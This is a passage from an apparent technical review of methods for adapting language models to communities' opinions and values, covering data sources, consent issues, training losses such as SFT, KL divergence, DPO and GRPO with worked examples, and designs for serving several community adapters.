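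Suppose one of these Democrats tweets to a friend that Dr Fauci is a hero and links to an article. The conversion replaces the friend's username with a placeholder, deletes the link, and adds the remaining text to the Democratic file without the author's name or the surrounding conversation. There is no prompt or target answer because the model learns to continue such text. The team dropped tweets of fewer than ten tokens and kept 4,759,441 from each party, about 100 million words. At one bit per token, that is somewhat more information than a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B should be able to store.

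After training, the Democratic model's most likely continuation of "Dr. Fauci is a" was "hero", and the Republican model's was "liar". The team generated 1,000 continuations for each of 30 public figures and groups, and used how positive they were to predict which party's voters rated each one more highly in a national survey. The predictions were 97.3% accurate. Searching the tweets for surnames and measuring the sentiment of the matching tweets was 93.3% accurate, so the trained models added little on this task. The task is also easy, because it requires only predicting which party is more favourable, not what share of its voters hold a view.

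In one check, about 65% of the Republican model's generated tweets and 70% of the Democratic model's also appeared in the training data. Many were probably short, common phrases, but some of the models' apparent opinions may be one person's exact words. Jiang and colleagues recommend fewer passes through the data and more random sampling to reduce this overlap.

Forum threads include replies, so they suit a chatbot better than isolated posts. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, used six collections of posts, including a Christian forum, a Muslim forum and Reddit groups on cryptocurrency and COVID-19. They turned each thread into pairs of one post and one comment, with a marker between them, and cut every pair off at 128 tokens. This removes the context of comments that answer other comments, and the endings of long arguments.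 The conversion also ignores votes, so unpopular comments count as much as popular ones.

### Conversations written by a larger model

When a community's own conversations are hard to obtain, a larger model can write imitations. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) did this for China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. GPT-4 first rewrote general social scenarios to fit each country, changing the names, jobs and places. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then played the characters, each with a private goal. The models' instructions described the country in a few phrases, such as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective" for China.

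One scenario starts with a tourist looking for a restroom in a shopping mall. In the finished conversation, Li Wei, a 35-year-old security guard, gives directions to Zhang Qi, who is 45, and offers to escort him there. The larger model also labels the purpose of each turn, and it attributes the offer to the respect that Chinese custom requires towards someone older. The smaller model trains on each conversation twice, once from each character's side, and also learns to predict the labels.

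GPT-4 removed conversations that it judged poor or culturally wrong. The team simulated each of 209 Japanese scenarios twice and kept 69 conversations. The United Kingdom had the most conversations, with 143.

Training on these conversations brought the answers of six of seven small models closer to those of WVS respondents. The seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, started closest to the survey and became slightly worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the model's answers and the respondents' (0 means identical) fell from 0.601 to 0.511. Training on maths dialogues lowered it only to 0.582, and training on conversations about Wikipedia articles made no difference.

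This result is somewhat circular, because the phrases that described each country to the larger model came partly from the country's position on the WVS map of values, and the WVS was also the test. But training on conversations about dishes, holidays and music, written with the same procedure, did not help, so the country descriptions alone do not explain the gain.

The more serious problem is that no Chinese or Mexican person wrote any of the "Chinese" or "Mexican" replies. The team asked two people from each culture to judge a sample of the labels. These evaluators accepted 92% of the culture-specific labels for Japan but only 61% for Germany. Some gave opposite verdicts on the same material, and one pointed out that the verdict reflected only a single region. Liu and colleagues warn that the conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures.

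In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) have the model write both the questions and the answers, with and without a cultural prompt. Because this method uses no data from the community, it can only strengthen what the model already associates with a culture, including its errors.

### Ratings from people with known backgrounds

Rating datasets pair written answers with human judgements, and some also record who made each judgement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the first large collection of this kind, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023 to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on subjects they chose themselves, and scored 68,371 answers. The team paid them £9 an hour and obtained informed consent.

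A PRISM record includes a profile of the participant, with their age, religion, education and a description of their values in their own words. It also includes their opening question, answers from up to four models, and a score from 1 to 100 for each answer. Suppose a participant asks about euthanasia and scores the four answers 82, 74, 40 and 15. To train with DPO, a developer turns these scores into up to six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The pairs don't include the scores, so the small difference between 82 and 74 counts as much as the large one between 82 and 15. The pairs also leave out the profile, but the developer can use it to select the participants whose ratings go into a group's adapter.

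Selecting PRISM participants by country leaves too few people for most countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, and planned for at least 300 people in each. That leaves at most 900 for everywhere else, or an average of about a dozen for each other country of birth. The participants are also disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English. PRISM could support an adapter for British or American users, or perhaps for a religious group across several countries, but it has too few participants from Jordan to support a Jordanian one.

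A second weakness is in the answers participants had to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious participant's rating shows only which one they disliked least.

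To find out how common this is, the team commissioned a YouGov survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers selected to express different values, and their choices varied widely in every country. When the team put the same questions to 21 language models, a set of four sampled answers contained one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that emphasised economic and physical security 30% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Four training methods, including SFT and DPO, had worked poorly for teaching a model these values from PRISM's original answers, and all four did much better with answers written as a contrasting set.

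Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators from the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so a developer can see how opinions differ on the same question.

The data still cover only five countries, and a model writes every answer. Annotators can choose the most suitable of four replies, but if none matches what a devout grandmother in Bahia would say, her view is missing from the training data. A project with enough money could let annotators write or edit a fifth answer.

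### Who may speak for a community

In all of these projects, outsiders decided who counted as a member. Anyone who followed two politicians was classed as a Republican, for example, and two countries represented the whole Arabic-speaking world. A good sample is evidence of what a group's members think, but it does not give a developer permission to publish a model in the group's name. That would require the agreement of a body the members accept, such as an elected council or an association, or at least a way for members to inspect and reject the adapter.

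Consent varies widely between the sources. PRISM's participants knew they were contributing to research on AI. Jiang and colleagues worked from public posts, so the roughly 255,000 Twitter users they labelled had no say. Wald and Pfahler removed usernames from their forum data, but the posters had not agreed to this use either. Reddit had since banned one of the groups, which opposed COVID-19 restrictions, so the researchers could no longer seek permission there.

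Jiang and colleagues discuss whether a model that predicts a community's opinions could erase its members' voices. They say their model is only an entry point and no substitute for engaging with the community. That answer is reasonable for a research tool that summarises public debate, but less so for a chatbot, whose users may never meet the people it imitates.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control of its community's data, though the data were speech recordings and not opinions. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori to read phrases aloud and collected about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people.

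Adapters make this kind of control more practical for language models. A community can train an adapter on rented hardware for a few dollars, keep the data and the adapter, and decide who may load it. If a contributor withdraws, the community can delete that person's records and retrain. But it cannot recall copies already downloaded, so it has to settle the terms before releasing anything.

### Are survey data extractive or out of date?

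Critics can object that people answered these surveys for social research, and that training on their answers builds a product from which they may not benefit. The usual reply is that the WVS is open to everyone, including the communities it describes, and that national teams carry it out. Surveys also reach people the other sources miss, such as those who never post online or work for Prolific. The WVS aims to represent all residents aged 18 and over, with at least 1,200 interviews in most countries. This coverage is a good argument for the quality of the data, but it does not resolve the problem of consent, because people who agreed to be counted in a national average did not thereby agree to have a model imitate them.

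The data are also ageing. Interviews for the seventh wave began in 2017 and ended in 2021, so an adapter trained on them today reflects opinions that are five to nine years old. Defenders can point out that values such as religiosity change slowly, that a new wave runs about every five years, and that retraining an adapter on it takes very little compute.

That reply is convincing for only some questions. Nine of CultureLLM's 50 questions concern elections, such as whether officials count votes fairly and whether voters have a genuine choice. Its Bengali answers come from Bangladesh, where mass protests brought down the government in 2024. A project should use fresh data for questions like these or leave them out.

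## Training objectives: the majority answer, the spread of answers, or a preference

Depending on the loss that training minimises, the same survey results can teach an adapter to give a group's most common answer, to reproduce the spread of its answers, or to prefer one reply to another. If 60% of a group answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, only some of the common losses are smallest when the adapted model gives yes a probability of 0.6.

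### Training on the majority answer

The simplest form of SFT uses the group's modal answer as its target. For a target answer y of T tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of earlier tokens in the answer, and π is the adapted model's probability for the next token. If the answer is the single token "yes" and the model gives it probability p, the loss is −log p. This loss is 0.51 at p = 0.6 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, and it reaches zero only at p = 1. If 60% of the group answers "yes", training on the majority answer would therefore move a model that already matched the group exactly away from that 60% share.

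A unanimous group would produce the same training example as this divided one, so the adapter cannot learn which questions divide people. CultureLLM has the same limitation because it trains on a single target answer for each question.

### Training on the whole distribution

The alternative is to weight each possible answer by the share of people who chose it:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\sum_{a} P_H(a)\,\log P_M(a) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

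As before, $P_H$ is the group's share and $P_M$ is the model's probability. This loss, called cross-entropy, is smallest at p = 0.6. Above 0.6, the second term grows faster than the first shrinks, so training pushes p back down.

Even at its minimum the loss is 0.67, because the group itself disagrees. Subtracting that fixed amount leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

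$$D_{KL}(P_H \,\|\, P_M) = 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{p} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{1-p}$$

A model that splits its answers 99/1 diverges from the group by about 1.18 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A model that splits them 50/50 diverges by only 0.02 nats, although it has learned nothing about the group.

The order of the two distributions affects how heavily the model is penalised for ignoring the minority. With the group's distribution first, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for "no" approaches zero. In the reverse order, it could never exceed 0.51 nats for a model that leans towards yes.

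SFT can reach the same optimum if the training set contains one example per respondent, labeled with that person's answer. With sixty "yes" examples and forty "no" examples, the average loss is exactly −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). The majority-answer version fails because of its target, not because of the SFT loss.

### SubPOP: 22 American groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, applied the distribution loss to SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers to a question. Each of the 22 groups consists of Americans who share a region, education level, gender, race, income bracket, party, ideology or religion. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew Research Center polls. The other 133, used only for testing, come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

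Each prompt begins with a survey question and an answer that identifies the group, such as "Which part of the United States do you currently live in?", and then asks the new question with lettered options. The loss compares the model's probability for each letter with the share of the group that chose that option. Because the prompt names the group, one adapter serves all 22 groups. It has rank 8 and changes only the query and value matrices.

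The team trained four models that had only been pretrained. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and the group's, which measures how much probability must move along the answer scale, and how far, for the two to match. OpinionQA here means about 500 contentious Pew poll questions held out from training.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
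|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, adapter | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best prompt | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, adapter | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Prompting Llama-2-7B did hardly better than giving every option the same probability, which scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey (lower is better). Resampling the real respondents gives 0.031 and 0.033, about the best scores that can be expected of any model.

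Suh and colleagues say training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative, but the averages in the table show reductions of 32% to 40%. A comparison that allows for sampling noise gives a figure close to 46% for Llama-2-7B, whose adapter closed an average of 46.7% of the distance between the prompted model and the resampled respondents.

The study also compared targets by training Llama-2-7B three ways. Training on only the most common answer gave a distance of 0.163 on OpinionQA, a small improvement on the untrained model's 0.173. Repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency, with 100 copies per question, gave 0.107, and training on the answer shares gave 0.106. These last two results are practically equal, as expected mathematically, but using the shares needs a hundredth of the examples. Training directly on the Wasserstein distance gave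 much the same result, but the team preferred KL divergence because it works for answers that have no natural order.

A model can get better at predicting a group's most common answer while getting worse at matching the group's spread of answers. Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, a method in which several models trained on community text each propose an answer and a larger model combines them. It chose the wrong top answer on 55.6% of OpinionQA questions, compared with 72.7% for prompting alone. But the distance between its answer distributions and the groups' was 0.285, much worse than giving every answer equal probability.

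The adapter also worked for groups outside its training data. No training example mentioned age, yet the distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. Training reduced the distance for all the unseen groups by 43.1% on average, only slightly less than for the groups in the training data. The reductions were smallest for respondents of "other" race (27.5%), a mixed group with little in common, and for Orthodox Christians (29.8%), a group with few respondents.

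Naming the right group in the prompt helped, so general improvement does not explain all of this. In the real surveys, people with similar levels of education answer more alike than people with very different levels. The adapted model reproduced that pattern across six education levels after training on only two, while the untrained model did not.

More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

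### How much of the gain is just lower confidence?

An overconfident model can match a divided population's answers more closely just by becoming less confident on every question, so a fair test needs a comparison that lowers confidence without teaching any opinions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes such a comparison. Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with cross-entropy loss on the American public's overall answers to 70% of the 1,506 questions in the full OpinionQA set.

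For comparison, Jo adjusted the untrained model's temperature, a number that divides the scores behind its probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the distribution but never changes the order of the answers. The average distance was 0.22 without adjustment, 0.17 with the best single temperature, and 0.13 for the trained model on questions it had not seen. Adjusting the temperature therefore achieved more than half of the trained model's improvement. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question gave 0.11, but this requires knowing the public's answers in advance.

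Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others, and results improved for nearly every pair of topics. The largest gains were in trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19, and in attitudes to online life after training on questions about technology companies and AI. These gains make sense, since opinions on one topic in each pair predict opinions on the other. The improvement across nearly all pairs is weaker evidence of transfer, because training on any topic also teaches the model to be less confident.

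Written answers are harder to fit. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each answered by a hundred people. One example is naming something people read besides books. An answer can take several tokens, so the training data form a tree. At each point, the loss compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the shares of people whose answers continue that way. It gives the first token 5 to 20 times as much weight as the others, because the rest of the answer depends on it. On new questions, training reduced the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match the respondents' answers from about 74% to about 67%. The share of questions where none of the model's answers matched any of theirs fell from 30% to 20%.

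The two kinds of training had different side effects. The model trained on survey options did worse on most of the MMLU exam topics Jo plotted, possibly because MMLU also uses lettered options and the model had learned to spread its probability over them. The model trained on *Family Feud* did better on MMLU, but it stopped partway through about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

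### Training on preferences

DPO's loss for one pair of answers is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the one training started from. The expression in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how large the margin must be for the loss to be small.

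Suppose the reference model gives yes and no equal probability, and every pair prefers the group's majority answer. The margin is then log(p/(1 − p)). The table compares the three losses for the 60/40 group, with β = 0.1.

| p | SFT on the majority answer | KL divergence from the group | DPO, majority always preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
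| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 3.01 | 0.34 |

Once p reaches 0.99, SFT can reduce its loss by almost nothing more. DPO still has most of its initial loss, and its gradient with respect to the margin is about three quarters as large as at the start. No finite margin brings the DPO loss to zero, so training keeps widening the margin until the run ends.

Making the pairs reflect the real split, with yes preferred in 60% of them and no in 40%, may not fix this. The loss is then lowest where σ(β × margin) = 0.6, which means that β × margin is log 1.5, or 0.405. If β is 0.1, dividing by it gives a margin of 4.05, so p is about 0.98 instead of 0.6.

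Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result for two answers. If a share s of raters prefers an answer, its probability after ideal training is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; s^{1/\beta}$$

The same formula holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of strength β. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, the majority answer in an 80/20 split rises from 80% to 99.9999%. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-rated answer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes.

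Experiments show the same imbalance. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), the margins of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B during DPO rose for pairs that expressed the majority's preference, but were negative and kept falling for pairs that expressed the smallest minority's preference.

The formula also contains the reference model, so the base model's slant affects the result. If the base model gives the group's majority answer a probability of only 1%, ideal training on the 60/40 pairs would raise it to just 37%. Setting β to 1 removes the stretching but not the effect of the base model's slant, and p would end at 1.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Such cases are plausible because instruction-tuned models often put nearly all their probability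 on one option.

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which replaces the single β with two settings. One, α, controls how varied the answers are, and β now controls only the pull towards the reference:

$$L_{\text{SPL}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

With α = 1 and an even reference, the 60/40 pairs produce a 60/40 model. In tests with LoRA on Mistral-7B, however, reply quality fell as α approached 1, and a value between β and 1 worked best. One likely reason is that some disagreement between raters is error. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the test dataset, and where carelessness caused the disagreement, favouring the majority reduces the noise. But DPO treats careless disagreement the same way as sincere disagreement, such as a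 60/40 split on whether religion should shape public life.

### DiverValue-Bench: large margins and small transfer

In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 23,763 answer pairs from PRISM, covering 1,396 people from 74 countries and regions. They trained LoRA adapters with DPO on the pairs for about 80% of these participants. GPT-4o sorted each participant's stated preferences into seven qualities, including creativity, factuality and safety, then wrote questions, each with one answer that suited the participant and one that deliberately did not. In a blind check of 6,406 examples, reviewers who made a clear choice picked the intended answer 96.8% of the time. The pairs are therefore consistent, but they mostly reflect how a person likes to be answered and contain little about a community's opinions.

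Liang and colleagues applied rank-16 adapters to the query, key and value matrices of LLaMA-2 and Qwen models. They used β = 0.1, made three passes through the data and repeated each run with three random seeds. The prompt included the participant's profile, and no participant appeared in both the training and test sets.

Their score compares the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the suitable and unsuitable answers. They calculated the percentage of pairs in which the suitable answer led by more than each of six thresholds (0, 0.2, 2, 4, 6 and 8), then averaged the six percentages. The four models' scores rose from about 27% to between 78% and 89%. On an outside test of helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, the models gained only 1.2 to 2.3 points and stayed at or below about 22%.

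The improvement on the main test is less impressive than it looks, because widening the margin, as in the 60/40 example, raises the score. If few of the untrained models' differences exceeded 2, a score of 27% means that they already ranked at least 80% of pairs correctly, and training mainly made the differences larger. Qwen-14B's final score of 88.8% requires at least 66% of the differences to exceed 6. In those pairs, the tokens of the unsuitable answer had an average probability (a geometric mean) below 1 in 400, although GPT-4o had written it in ordinary English.

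### A reward for following a norm

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score what the model writes, but it doesn't need target answers. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) based their scores on the World Values Survey. They kept 62 questions on which countries clearly differ, grouped them into eight themes, and rewrote each country's dominant answer as a sentence stating a norm. One norm for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

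During training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writes several replies to a question, and GPT-4o-mini compares each with the country's norms on that theme. A reply that contradicts any of them scores −1, one that supports at least one scores +1, and an evasive or unrelated reply scores 0. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reply's reward $r_i$ with the others:

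$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of replies with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ and lowers that of the rest. Two further terms limit the size of each update and keep the model near a reference. If six of eight replies to the 60/40 question argue for yes and two for no, the six get +0.58 each and the two get −1.73 each. These values all reach zero only when all eight replies agree, so this reward also leads to the majority answer.

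The study trained a separate model for each of nine countries, with 500 questions per country. On a 0–100 score for similarity to national survey answers, the untrained model averaged 72.5, SFT 75.9 and CultureRL 79.5. The norms helped most for Iraq, where CultureRL scored 86.4 and SFT 75.0, while the two methods scored almost the same for the United States. Training one model on all nine countries raised SFT to 79.5 and CultureRL to 82.8, so pooling the data helped about as much as changing the objective.

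The free-text replies differ more clearly. When asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a parent's care or funeral, the Iraqi CultureRL model answered yes and cited family duty. The Iraqi SFT model listed considerations on both sides, although it chose the dominant answer on survey questions about such duties. This suggests SFT taught it to pick the dominant survey option without affecting what it writes.

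The norms and the main test both came from the survey, which probably inflates the method's results. Nearly one reward in five may also be wrong, because the judge agreed with human labels on only 81% of 101 Chinese examples.

### Fitting the effect of each attribute

All the losses so far treat each group separately. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on how answers change when one attribute of a person changes. It describes people in 14 countries by gender, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status, each with two values.

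Suppose that 60% of married, college-educated women in a country's cities answer yes, and 50% of the men who match them in everything else. The effect of gender in this case is 10 percentage points. For a question with K ordered options, the loss is

$$L_{\text{effect}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\Delta F_M(k) - \Delta F_H(k)\right|$$

where ΔF(k) is the difference between the women's and the men's share of answers up to option k, in the model (M) or the survey (H). Adding up the shares in order makes a shift to a distant option count more than a shift to the next one.

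This loss does not constrain the overall level of the probabilities. A model that gives yes a probability of 95% for the women and 85% for the men gets the effect exactly right but both probabilities wrong. Training therefore has two stages. The first pass through the data uses SFT on each subgroup's most common answer, and the second uses only the effect loss. The adapter has rank 8.

Luo and colleagues also trained the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with several other objectives. Each score is 100 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance in per cent, averaged over the 14 countries. The prompts name either one attribute or all four. The second column gives the value of p that each objective would reach for the 60/40 group, ignoring any penalty for moving away from the reference.

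| Objective | Best p | One attribute | Four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 81.25 | 80.60 |
| SFT on the modal answer | 1 | 80.30 | 79.33 |
| DPO, the more common answer preferred | 1 | 81.56 | 81.30 |
| PPO, reward equal to the answer's share | 1 | 80.42 | 80.15 |
| GRPO, reward for answers the model underuses | 0.6 | 83.85 | 82.81 |
| SimLLM, SFT on survey distributions | 0.6 | 84.49 | 83.79 |
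| Effect loss only | not fixed | 82.68 | 82.36 |
| ACE-Align, both stages | not fixed | 85.87 | 85.42 |

The objectives that settle at 1 ended within a point or so of the untrained model, and two of them made it worse. A model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, earns the highest average reward by always giving the most common answer. The GRPO reward here differs from CultureRL's because it turns negative once the model gives an answer more often than people do. Reinforcement learning can therefore fit a distribution if the reward is designed for it.

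ACE-Align's lead over SimLLM and GRPO is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some methods may also have been undertrained, since all of them apparently used a learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of the rate SubPOP used for its 7-billion-parameter models. The ranking also changed with Qwen3-8B. ACE-Align still came first, but SFT on the modal answer helped slightly and GRPO did not help.

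ACE-Align's first stage alone made Llama worse, so it is not obvious why the full method works. Fitting the differences between groups probably forces the model to become less certain, because it cannot show a 10-point difference between two groups while giving an answer 99% probability for both. The method also narrowed the gap in scores between richer and poorer countries from 3.40 to 1.11 points on the World Values Survey. Its targets can be noisy because a subgroup needs only ten respondents. With ten people and a true share of 60%, the measured share is typically off by about 15 points.

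### Choosing an objective

The distribution loss is the right choice for forecasting how a population will answer. Developers usually already have the share of people who gave each answer, and the loss takes no more compute than ordinary SFT. DPO is a poor choice for this task, even when its preference pairs are exactly proportional to those shares.

A chat assistant that takes one stance must write convincing replies, which a loss over answer letters does not train it to do. SFT on written answers, DPO and a norm-based reward all suit this purpose. In a matched comparison of adapters for 13 American groups, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*) found that DPO matched the most common answer more often than SFT did. They make no claim about the spread of answers within a group.

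If a model might be used to give either the majority answer or the spread of answers, it makes sense to train it on the distribution first. An operator can take the most probable answer from a model that predicts a 60/40 split, but can't recover the 40% from a model that answers yes 99% of the time. The predicted split could also be used to tell users that about four in ten members of the group disagree.

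## Serving several communities from one base model

An operator who serves several communities has to match each question with the right adapter, or combine several communities' views into one answer. Researchers have tried four designs, which differ in what the operator trains and stores, and in how a new community joins.

| Design | Training | Storage | When a question arrives | Adding a community |
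|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per group | A separate adapter on each group's data | Base model and all adapters | The user picks a group, and the server applies its adapter | Train another adapter |
| Community models advising a larger model | A small model for each community | The small models; the larger one can belong to another company | Each small model writes a comment, and the larger model answers with the comments in view | Train another small model |
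| Router over adapters | Several adapters and sometimes the router | Base model, adapters and router | The router picks one adapter or mixes a few | Train another adapter, or retrain the mixture |
| Adapter generated from text | One shared adapter and a network that adjusts it | Base model, shared adapter and network | The network turns a description of the group into settings for the adapter | Write a description |

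### One adapter per group

*OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) trained 11 LoRA adapters on Llama 2 13B, covering four regions, two political camps, two genders and three age groups. The data came from 13 Reddit forums, such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives, where anyone may ask a question but only members of the named group should answer. Post titles served as requests and the most upvoted replies as target answers, giving 11,000 to 20,000 pairs per group. Visitors to the project's website typed a question, picked a category such as politics, and saw one answer per group side by side. When asked for two reputable television news channels, the German adapter named ZDF and ARD, and the American one named CNN and Fox News.

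The team had first fully fine-tuned a smaller model, using a different prompt for each group. Separate adapters made the groups' answers more distinct, though the team judged this by reading the answers and had also changed the base model. Some traits still mixed. The adapter for women answered a question about gun laws as an Australian, because the women who post on Reddit also have nationalities, ages and politics. Separate adapters also do not combine. The 11 groups allow 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 full combinations, and an adapter for one of them, such as conservative German women over 45, would need its own data.

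*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) still uses this design, training a separate LoRA adapter for each culture and dataset on a frozen Qwen3.5-27B. The main advantage of separate adapters is control, since an operator can inspect, replace or delete one community's adapter without changing the others. One server can also apply different adapters within the same batch.

### Community models that advise a larger one

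A community cannot train an adapter for a closed model unless the model's owner offers a training service. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen et al., 2024) works around this by training small models and giving their comments to the large one. It uses LoRA to adapt Mistral-7B separately to six bodies of text, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of the six resulting models comments on the user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways, matching the three kinds of pluralism.

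For Overton pluralism, the larger model summarises all the comments in one reply. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested group and bases its answer on that. For distributional pluralism, it answers the question once per comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distribution of answers given community i's comment, and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population. If three communities make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for "yes", the combined probability is 0.53.

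On OpinionQA, ChatGPT matched a group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with the comments and 53.1% without them. For questions about other countries, the method reduced the distance between the models' answers and national surveys by 14.9% on average. The reduction was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), probably because the six models were trained mostly on American sources. Adding a seventh model, trained on descriptions of African customs, reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% and hardly changed it for unrelated countries.

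The method's weak point is the larger model's role in writing the answer. Only about half of the comments were reflected in the final reply, and a third of the reply's sentences drew on none of them, so the larger model's own slant can return at this step. The spread of answers may also be poor, as SubPOP found when it tested the method. Running six extra models for every question also takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues reply that six models of 7 billion parameters add little to the computation of one with hundreds of billions, which is fair for a large commercial service but not for a community that runs an 8-billion-parameter model.

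### A router that names the culture

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes CultureManager, a system that keeps one LoRA adapter per culture and uses the frozen base model to choose between them. The system gives the model the user's text and a list of cultures, and prompts it to pick the one that fits the text's language, expressions and context. The server then loads that culture's adapter. If the model outputs "Others", the server loads no adapter, so the unchanged base model handles text from an unlisted culture.

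The system's training data also differ from those of earlier projects. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture, a search agent collects web pages, and GPT-4o turns them into about 1,000 labelled examples in the format of the final task. For example, the training examples for detecting offensive Arabic posts are posts labelled 1 or 0. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system had the highest average F1 score for four of five cultures. On Chinese tasks, it scored 49.6, compared with 36.4 for the best alternative. Much of this gain probably comes from training on examples in the task's format, since most of the alternatives were trained on survey questions.

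The router identified the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks, and less often for spam. But these tests were easy for a router, because many of the texts were posts and comments in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish or Turkish, and the language was nearly enough to identify the culture. If a Jordanian asks in English whether to move in with a partner, the router has much less evidence of the user's culture.

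### CuMA: mixing adapters by profile

*CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the router a description of the user as well as the text. It has eight LoRA adapters, called experts, on the query and value matrices of every layer and mixes two of them for each token.

The first step turns the user's profile into a sentence $t_d$, for example one describing a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand. A small frozen embedding model E converts the sentence into 1,024 numbers:

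$$e_d = E(t_d)$$

The router then joins this vector to h, the base model's current representation of the token, and computes a score for each expert:

$$s = W_r\,[h \oplus e_d]$$

The symbol ⊕ means that one list of numbers follows the other. The equation shows a single matrix $W_r$, but the working system uses a small two-layer network. The router keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

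$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top 2}} e^{s_j}}$$

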